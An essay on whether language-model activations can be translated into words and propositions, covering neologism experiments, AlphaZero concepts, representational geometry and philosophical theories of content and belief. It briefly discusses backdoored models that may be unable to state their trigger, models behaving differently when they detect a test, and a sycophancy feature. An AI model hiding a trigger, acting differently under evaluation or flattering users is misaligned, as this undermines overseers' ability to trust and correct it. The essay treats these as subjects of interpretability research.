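*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide up the world differently, so we need new words for machine concepts. Its best-known example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has yet identified the general concept behind it, if there is one.

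New words could also reduce wishful thinking about what a network represents. In 2017 OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called the unit the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that the network's concept may differ from ours in ways they haven't yet discovered.

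Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that some machine concepts can't be expressed briefly in existing words. They accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in those words, though perhaps at great length, but they object that such descriptions are impractical. It would be like having to explain what a house is every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form combinations such as "houseboat". They leave open whether any concept is inexpressible at every length, so the paper's title makes a stronger claim than their argument supports.

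### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

The same group then tested whether a model could explain a new word in English. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), they added one made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model. They kept the model's existing weights fixed and trained only the new word's vector.

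For example, to teach a word for single-sentence answers, the researchers took ordinary questions, added "Give me a ~ answer" with the new word in the gap, and paired them with single-sentence answers. Training adjusted the word's vector to make those answers more likely. The model was never given a definition. The researchers then asked it for synonyms of the word and for descriptions of the answers the word called for.

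A description could sound plausible and still be wrong, so they replaced the new word with the description and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They scored the result as

score = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

Gemma normally averaged 42.9 sentences per answer, and the training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% corresponds to an average of about two sentences. The table gives the scores for the new word, a long description and the best one-word synonym.

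| What the training examples showed | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

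The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words they described, even though Gemma had no training in defining those words. To produce each description, Gemma answered a dozen questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into an instruction. But Gemini may sometimes have described the style of Gemma's answers instead of their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often while answering.

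A high score also doesn't show that a description has the right meaning. The training examples for wrong answers were deliberately wrong, but the description was an instruction to produce things like random words, strings of characters and misspellings. Following it made the answers even more wrong than the training examples, which explains the 127% score. "Lyon" and "xqv" are both wrong answers to "What is the capital of France?", but a description that leads the model to prefer "xqv" defines "wrong answer" poorly.

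The one-word synonyms show the problem more clearly. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the learned word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Although this looked like a mistake, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that "lack" reproduced the terse tone of the learned word better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

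A translation that uses "lack" in this way passes the replacement test but doesn't help the reader, because the word doesn't have its ordinary meaning. To find out whether a definition works for people, we would have to test it on them, for example by asking them to read it and then pick which of several answers the new word had produced.

All seven behaviours in the table also started out as English instructions to another model, so we already knew that words for them existed. Another experiment came closer to a concept without a name. The researchers trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would find more probable than a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt. We can say in English what the word was trained on, but not which qualities make an answer probable. The researchers measured only how well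 this word controlled the answers, so we don't know whether Gemma could have defined it.

### Learning AlphaZero's concepts from examples

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It isn't a language model, but it plays better than any person, so it is a good place to look for concepts that people lack. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations.

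Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar ones. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. If z⁺ is the activation at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ is the activation at the same step of the worse one, they looked for a vector v that satisfies

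v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, and chose the v with the smallest total of absolute coordinates. Such a vector stands for something that the preferred line has more of. They kept only vectors whose examples helped a weaker version of AlphaZero to improve, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then removed another 27.1% of the rest, because these were no easier to build from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games.

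Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

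These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. The study also can't show that words would have failed, because Schut and colleagues' method doesn't produce verbal descriptions, so no player learned from one.

The researchers did try to describe some concepts themselves. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later justified giving up the queen. These moves are easy to describe, but it is much harder to say what they have in common with a second puzzle for the same concept, in which a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice. The researchers summarize the concept as exploiting the opponent's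 weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which is probably true but would hardly help anyone choose a move.

Examples may have worked because a good description would have been too long. They may also have taught the players a skill that isn't a proposition. People learn to recognise a face without learning a sentence that would let a stranger recognise it. If some of a model's states are more like such skills, effability doesn't apply to them, because it is a thesis about what we can think or mean.

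### Numbers and weekdays on circles

Language models often lay out related concepts along a curve, and a sentence can specify a position on at least some of these curves. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized models represent whole numbers on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 37 sits seven tenths of the way round, in the same place as 47. On the circle with period 100, it sits 37 hundredths of the way round, and 47 is further along. The sentence "The number is 37" fixes the position on every circle, although it doesn't describe how the model stores the number.

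The days of the week are a harder case. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that models arrange the days in a circle and use that circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In an idealized circle, the days are evenly spaced, 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so going from Monday to Wednesday means turning by about 102.9°.

An activation at 64°, a quarter of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday, might represent a time late on Tuesday, or it might represent that the day is probably Tuesday but possibly Wednesday. Its position between the two days might also represent nothing. In the first two cases, "It is Tuesday" would leave out part of what the activation represents, but a slightly longer sentence would include it.

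Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested these possibilities, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences that combined a weekday with a clock time. As the 2024 study had suggested, early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. But the shift never exceeded 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as the clock times did.

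The model did represent the time of day, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. When the researchers pushed an activation around the circle towards the next day, the hour the model predicted for a train hardly changed. Pushing it in the perpendicular direction changed the prediction by one or two hours.

Uncertainty between two days mostly made the activation for a day stronger or weaker, so it didn't fill the gaps either. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters. Small changes also affected later layers least near the seven days and more between them, as we would expect if the model has seven separate states. Researchers drew the curve that connects them.

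A model can represent "Tuesday evening" by combining a day with a time, much as the phrase does. The seven points on the circle of days correspond to seven ordinary words, so the circle is less of a challenge to translation into words than it looked.

### Quantities that really are continuous

Other curves may be continuous. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examined how a model decides where to break a line of text, and found that the model represents the number of characters written so far as a position on a twisting curve. Ten features from a sparse autoencoder were enough to approximate 150 values, because two or three neighbouring features are active at a time and their strengths fix a position between them. A list of the active features without their strengths would give only a rough range, while the phrase "83 characters so far" gives the exact count.

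The count may not explain everything about the activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, where an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance. The other 31% could be noise or information that the count leaves out.

Unlike character counts, temperature and colour have intermediate values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a model's answers about them changed smoothly as the researchers moved its activation along the curve. A sentence can still state a temperature as precisely as we like. "21.4 degrees" is more precise than "21 degrees", and each further digit makes the range ten times narrower. The number describes the weather, so stating it is different from listing the coordinates of an activation.

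Colours are harder to convey, because most readers can't imagine a shade from its numerical code. Human perception raises the same problem, since we can tell apart far more shades than we have concepts for, as Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982. John McDowell replied in 1994 that we can think of any of them as "that shade" while we are looking at it. A decoder could use the same approach and print "The model takes the wall to be this colour" next to a patch of the colour, so that the reader can see the shade the words refer to. AlphaZero's puzzles served a similar purpose for the grandmasters.

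### Pictures, maps and sentences

Fred Dretske described a more general difference between pictures and sentences in 1981. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" can be true however full the cup is. A photograph can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and what shape the cup is. In Dretske's terms, the sentence carries the information in digital form and the photograph in analogue form.

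An activation may be like a photograph. One sentence about it states only one fact, but we can add more sentences. A long enough description could therefore include everything the activation represents, at least if each detail can be described in words.

Maps differ from sentences in another way. A map of 100 towns needs only 200 numbers, two coordinates for each town, but it shows the distances between all 4,950 pairs of towns. Moving one town on the map changes 99 distances at once, and if we had written each distance as a sentence, we would have to correct 99 sentences. We could instead write 100 sentences that give each town's coordinates, without losing any information about location, but a reader would have to redraw the map to see which towns lie close together.

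Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a thinker could reason with maps as well as with sentences. Maps combine their parts by their own rules, but they can't easily express some things that sentences can, such as "One of these towns has a bakery", because a bakery symbol has to go in a particular place. A decoder that translates a map-like state into sentences might therefore give the impression that the model can represent "some", "or" and "if" in that format.

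Modell and colleagues have worked out when a model's activations would form a map in this sense. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* explains their result: if similar values of a concept get similar activations and different values get different ones, the activations form a shape with the same topology as the concept. For example, a concept whose values run in a circle gives a closed loop. If the activations also become less similar as the values move apart, at least over short distances, lengths along the shape recover the distances between the values.

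The weekday example shows that we have to test case by case whether real models meet these conditions. Barenholtz also found that Llama-2 poorly predicts where places lie within a country, which gives little reason to think that it has a detailed map of the world. Even if a model had a perfect map, we could state its contents in words. But the description would be harder to use than the map, and there would be no fact about *which* of the many true sentences about the map the model represents.

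### What a model can't report

A model may also fail to say something that is easy to put into words. In the experiment with new words, "Use the word 'like' very often" would have been a perfect definition, but the description based on Gemma's answers scored only 32%. Qwen3-8B also seemed to encode more about a blogger's age than it could report when asked. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned.

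Backdoors may be a more serious example. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that such models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, but by default couldn't output the trigger.

One possible reason is that recognising something doesn't require the ability to produce it. A well-designed website stores only a scrambled version of each user's password. When a user types a password, the site scrambles it in the same way and checks whether the two versions match. The site can recognise the right password, but nobody can read the password from its records. If a model had learned to recognise its trigger in a similar way, it might be unable to state the trigger, and an outsider with full access to the weights might have to find it by trial and error. Researchers don't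 know how many real backdoors work like this.

A better verbaliser would help only if the activation contained the missing information. When the trigger is present, the model has to register it somehow, and a probe or verbaliser might detect that. On ordinary inputs, information about the trigger may exist only in the weights, not in the activations. We could then translate every activation on those inputs correctly and never learn what the trigger is, even if it is a single English word.

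## Does an internal state have one correct translation into a proposition?

Contradictory translations might fit the same internal state. One verbaliser could translate the state as "the model believes it is being tested", and another as "the model merely finds the prompt artificial". Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what gives a state its content, a question philosophers asked about people long before language models existed.

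### What a thought log would record

Chalmers wants decoders to recover whole propositions, because "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" share their concepts. He also wants them to recover the model's attitude towards each proposition. A model that believes there has been an earthquake might send help, while one that gives this a credence of 0.1 might check the news first. A model that only supposes it for the sake of argument might do nothing, and one that has an earthquake as a goal would be dangerous.

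A thought log would therefore list both the attitude and the proposition. In Chalmers's simplified example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence of 0.8, that moving its queen to f8 will win. It then adopts the goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others and which parts of the network produced them. Chalmers calls these extensions reason logging and mechanism logging.

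The log can't be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also has a standing belief that either it is raining or pigs can fly, and any other sentence could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or letting users search for the ones they want.

A list of active features falls short of such a log, partly because a feature's label may not name a concept the model is using. Anthropic's researchers found a "sycophancy" feature that activates when a model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so the feature may correspond to a tendency to flatter rather than to the concept of flattery.

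Chalmers also allows for generalised attitudes, which need not be beliefs or desires in the human sense, and whose contents need not be structured like sentences. For example, a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings has content because it can be accurate or inaccurate, and we might specify that content as a spatial structure. If a model represents a proposition that no existing language can express, the log may need new notation. Chalmers's programme therefore doesn't require every log entry to be translatable into English.

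### When are two propositions the same?

A translation is correct if it expresses the proposition that the state represents. Philosophers disagree about when two sentences express the same proposition, so the same translation can be correct under one theory and incorrect under another.

On one theory, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Suppose worlds differ only in whether there is rain and whether there is wind. Then there are four worlds: rain and wind, rain only, wind only, and neither. "It is raining" expresses the set containing the first two. "It is raining, and either there is wind or there isn't" expresses the same set, so if one sentence correctly translates an internal state, the other does too. Four worlds form only 2⁴ = 16 sets, so every sentence about rain and wind expresses one of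 16 propositions.

"2 + 2 = 4" is true in all four worlds, and so is every other necessary truth, such as "There are infinitely many primes". On this theory, they all express the same proposition, so either sentence would correctly translate a state that represents the other. That makes the theory a poor basis for logging mathematical reasoning. In the word problem about Carmen's puzzles, the steps 10 × 3 = 30 and 8 × 5 = 40 would get the same log entry. Any two arithmetic mistakes would also get the same entry as each other.

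In the main rival theory, propositions have parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these parts are the meanings of the words in the sentence, and their arrangement resembles the sentence's structure. On this theory, "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many primes" express different propositions because only the first involves addition. A decoder has to recover both the parts and their arrangement, as propositional probes do when they match Greg with "nurse" and Laura with "physicist".

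But a structured theory can also distinguish propositions that a model represents in the same way. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" are true in exactly the same worlds, but one contains the relation *right of* and the other *left of*. If a model stores only a position for each object, we have no reason to prefer either sentence as the translation.

Jago argues in *Hyperintensional Propositions* that extending the possible-worlds theory to separate necessary truths requires objects much like structured propositions, so the theories can converge and theorists can move freely between them. We would still have to decide how finely to divide the contents of a particular model's states. A sensible rule is to draw a distinction when it affects what the model does. We can then ignore the choice between a *left of* sentence and its *right of* equivalent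 unless the model treats them differently, but we have to distinguish the steps of a calculation.

### Different beliefs that explain the same behaviour

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language by observing its speakers, who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever one is present, so is the other. The linguist could ask more questions, but interpreting the answers requires translating other words, and the linguist can adjust those translations to fit either meaning.

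In the 1970s Donald Davidson developed the same problem for beliefs. What people say depends on what they believe and what their words mean, and what they do depends on what they believe and what they want. An interpreter can therefore change one part of the account, such as the beliefs, and adjust the other parts so that it still fits what the person says and does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the conclusion as the claim that there is no unique, correct way to determine meanings and beliefs.

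For a small example, suppose a model decides which patients should have a test for kidney disease. Let p be its credence that a patient has the disease, and suppose it treats missing a case as r times as bad as testing a healthy patient. Not testing has an expected cost of p·r, and testing has an expected cost of 1 − p. A model that minimises expected cost tests when

p·r ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/(r + 1)

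The threshold is 20% if missing a case is four times as bad as the other error, and 50% if both errors are equally bad. The table gives two possible sets of credences for three patients.

| Patient | Credence if a missed case is 4 times as bad | Credence if both errors are equally bad | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 31% | Don't test |
| Ben | 33% | 67% | Test |
| Cara | 50% | 80% | Test |

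The two accounts predict the same testing decision for every possible patient. The model tests when r times the odds, p/(1 − p), is at least 1. In the third column, the odds are four times as large and r is a quarter as large, so their product is the same. But the accounts differ on whether the model thinks that Ben is probably ill.

Offering the model a bet on Ben's illness wouldn't settle this, because its bets would also fit both accounts if we added to the equal-errors account that the model values winnings only a quarter as much when the patient is ill. If we asked for a probability and the model answered "33%", we could keep the equal-errors account only by saying that the model uses "33%" to mean what we call 67%.

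These additions are far-fetched, and Davidson would exclude them by a principle of charity, under which interpreters treat a speaker's beliefs as mostly true and consistent. That seems right, but it relies on the principle, since the behaviour alone couldn't exclude them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used the same threshold formula to test whether language models behave as if they had beliefs. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision with stated costs, a bet or a probability threshold. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

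For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that attributing a single degree of belief is useful. It doesn't refute the far-fetched account, which makes the same predictions on a different scale. Smolin and Wilder fixed the scale by assuming that a model's stated probabilities match its degree of belief on average, the kind of charitable assumption Davidson had in mind.

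A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies the indeterminacy argument to thought logs. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to record, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are those that make the best sense of its behaviour and organisation.

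### Does looking inside the model help?

Davidson's interpreter observes only behaviour. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, supposes instead that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would have happened in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Nobody knows this much about a person, but Chalmers notes that we can come close with a neural network, because we can read every activation and rerun the model under different conditions.

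This evidence would rule out many accounts of the kidney model. Suppose we found that the model adds two internal quantities, one that depends only on the patient and one that depends only on the instructions about costs, and orders the test when the sum is at least zero. We would then know that it separates the evidence about the patient from the costs, which its decisions alone might not reveal.

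Both accounts in the table could still fit. Taking logarithms turns the rule into ln(odds) + ln(r) ≥ 0. Ben's sum is 0.7 on both accounts. It is −0.7 + 1.4 if missing a case is four times as bad, and 0.7 + 0 if the errors are equally bad. The activations show how each quantity changes, but not which value of the first quantity stands for even odds. To determine that, we need a principle connecting the model's states to the world. For example, if a third of the patients like Ben in the training data had the disease, we might say that Ben's value stands for 33%.

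Theories of how mental states get their content are meant to supply such principles. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two conditions these theories have converged on. A state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide its behaviour. These conditions aren't enough, because a representation must also be capable of error. If bees sometimes trigger a frog's fly detector, a theory based only on what causes the state would imply that the detector represents "fly or bee", so the frog would never be wrong. Many theories therefore add that a state represents what evolution or training selected it to track.

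Researchers can then look for errors inside a model. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe shows that the model's activation encodes "plural". If changing the activation to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. But this test works only if the state's function is to track grammatical number, and we may not know the function of states with more abstract contents.

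The state that tracks evaluations is harder to translate. If nearly all the tests in a model's training looked artificial, "This is a test" and "This prompt looks artificial" fit its training history equally well. We could still distinguish them by giving the model realistic tests, and artificial-looking prompts that clearly aren't tests, and seeing which ones activate the state and how the model behaves. If the state responded to both features, we might have to accept a vaguer translation. So some apparent indeterminacy is just a lack of evidence, and that evidence is much easier to collect with access to the model.

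Even with full access to a very small network, researchers can find many explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. They listed every part of the network that could do the task alone, and every way of interpreting each part's neurons as logical operations that fit the activations. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

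A neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are on. The neuron represents that at least one input is on if we count any activation above 0 as "true", and that both are on if we count only 2 as "true". The rest of the computation rules out some of these readings, but many combinations of them remain possible.

These totals probably overstate the problem for translation. Méloux and colleagues allowed only true-or-false variables, whereas the neuron in my example is best described as counting the inputs. They also treated explanations as separate if the same operation was assigned to different neurons. And when they trained networks on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, which should restrict the possible readings. But language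 models are also large, and larger networks trained on a single task had many more explanations, so we can't tell which effect would be stronger.

The correct translation may also depend on facts outside the model. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that if a distant planet had a liquid just like water but with a different chemical composition, its inhabitants' word "water" would refer to that liquid. If one model were trained on text from Earth and another on text from that planet, they would then represent different propositions even if their activations were identical. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or using a description that would suit both models, such as "the clear liquid around here". Lewis also came to think that facts about Karl alone might not be enough. He wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) that he had posed the problem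 too individualistically, because Karl isn't the only being of his kind.

### When is an internal state a belief?

Even if we know that a state represents the proposition that Paris is in France, the model might believe this or might only be representing what somebody else thinks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating a state as a belief, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

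| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The states are mostly right about things the model should know | Good for simple facts |
| Coherence | They fit together logically and survive rephrasing | Early probes failed on negation; later ones do better |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading them works across subjects | Mixed |
| Use | The model relies on them to choose its output | Some, mainly from true-or-false questions |

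Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of well-known facts. The probe might instead be detecting what most Westerners believe. Coherence is easier to test than accuracy on questions that nobody can answer, since a model shouldn't represent as true both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd. But coherence isn't enough either, because the claims that are true in a consistent work of fiction are also coherent.

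The truth probes that failed on negated statements show why passing one test means little. One kind of probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the statements were negated. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain the failure. Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth, one that works generally and one that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could easily learn a mixture of the two.

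To test whether a model uses a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the belief and checking whether the model gets worse at a task that depends on it. For example, if we shift the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might advise someone to take a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella. Researchers have mostly run simpler tests, in which they alter the state and ask the model whether the statement is true. We need the harder tests because a state could affect these answers without affecting the model's other decisions.

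An edited belief can also be incoherent. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Saying that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome therefore predicts only some of its behaviour. Chalmers compares unstable answers to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person neither definitely has a belief nor definitely lacks it. A plain "yes" or "no" in a thought log would misrepresent such a state.

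Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. Models can't collect their winnings, so bets seemed a poor way to measure their credences. That argument is now much weaker. In Smolin and Wilder's tests of the best models, a model's answer to a single question about probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all its other answers. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was presented as a bet.

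The same experiments show that we can attribute some beliefs to the model in general but others only to a particular run, so a log must specify which kind it records. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just written.

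Whether all this counts as real belief depends on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires under every viable interpretationist theory. Other theories also require the right internal representations or even conscious experience. Chalmers's generalised attitudes are meant to let researchers continue the work without answering this question.

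### Belief, acceptance and intention

Friedman and Duede argue that Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria don't separate belief from acceptance. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, for example, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. An accepted proposition can be accurate, fit with others and guide action, so it could meet all four criteria.

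We can tell belief from acceptance by watching people in different situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable when only the practical stakes change, whereas people may accept a proposition in one situation and not in another. If a model treats a prompt as a test only when a mistake would be costly, it may be accepting this as a precaution rather than believing it.

Intentions raise a similar problem. When a model plans a rhyme, a second candidate word can influence the line even though the model ends the line with the first. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its plan the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also choose plans that leave a good alternative open. So the same activations support different translations, depending on what we think human intentions are like.

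Friedman and Duede conclude that both propositional and mechanistic accounts need evidence from behaviour across many contexts. They compare this to research on electric fish, which use electrical fields to locate objects. Scientists had been applying signals that covered the whole fish, and they discovered a filtering mechanism only after they observed how the fish catch prey and realised that prey produce narrow signals.

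The argument is a convincing criticism of studies that use a probe on one set of sentences and then claim to have found beliefs, but a less convincing reason to prefer behaviour to internal evidence, since researchers can combine the two. For example, they could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and check whether both the model's decisions and the probe's readings change. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is valuable, but think it can't be the largest part of the explanation.

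### What a list of propositions leaves out

Two networks can have the same beliefs but work differently. Suppose both output "yes" when asked whether the statement "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" is true. The first network has stored the whole statement and looks it up. The second has stored only that Paris is in France, and uses a general procedure for "or" to derive the full statement. A thought log that includes standing beliefs would have the same entry for both.

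The difference matters for predicting the effects of a change. If we edit the fact about Paris, the second network's output will no longer agree with the "or" statement, but the first network's output may. If we damage the procedure for "or", only the second network will fail, both on this statement and on thousands of other "or" statements. Critics therefore argue that describing the circuits is more useful, because it shows what a network has stored and what it computes.

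A log restricted to active attitudes would capture some of this. The second network has to retrieve the fact about Paris before it answers, so that fact might appear as an earlier entry. Mechanism logging would also record which parts of the network produced each attitude. But the critics could fairly say that the added information about circuits is then what distinguishes the two networks.

Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better than a description of its attitudes. Attitudes are still useful because they give reasons that people can understand and capture what different mechanisms have in common. If two networks both want to pass a test and believe they are taking one, we can expect both to try to give the answers they think the examiner wants, even if no circuit in one resembles any in the other.

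Some philosophers think that belief and desire are crude categories that science should replace, even for people. Chalmers replies that we may well need better categories for AI systems, but that any useful explanation will probably still mention something like goals and models of the world. An AI system's psychology could also be quite unlike ours. Chalmers expects only that it will follow some version of the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, because a state that played no such role would hardly count as a desire.
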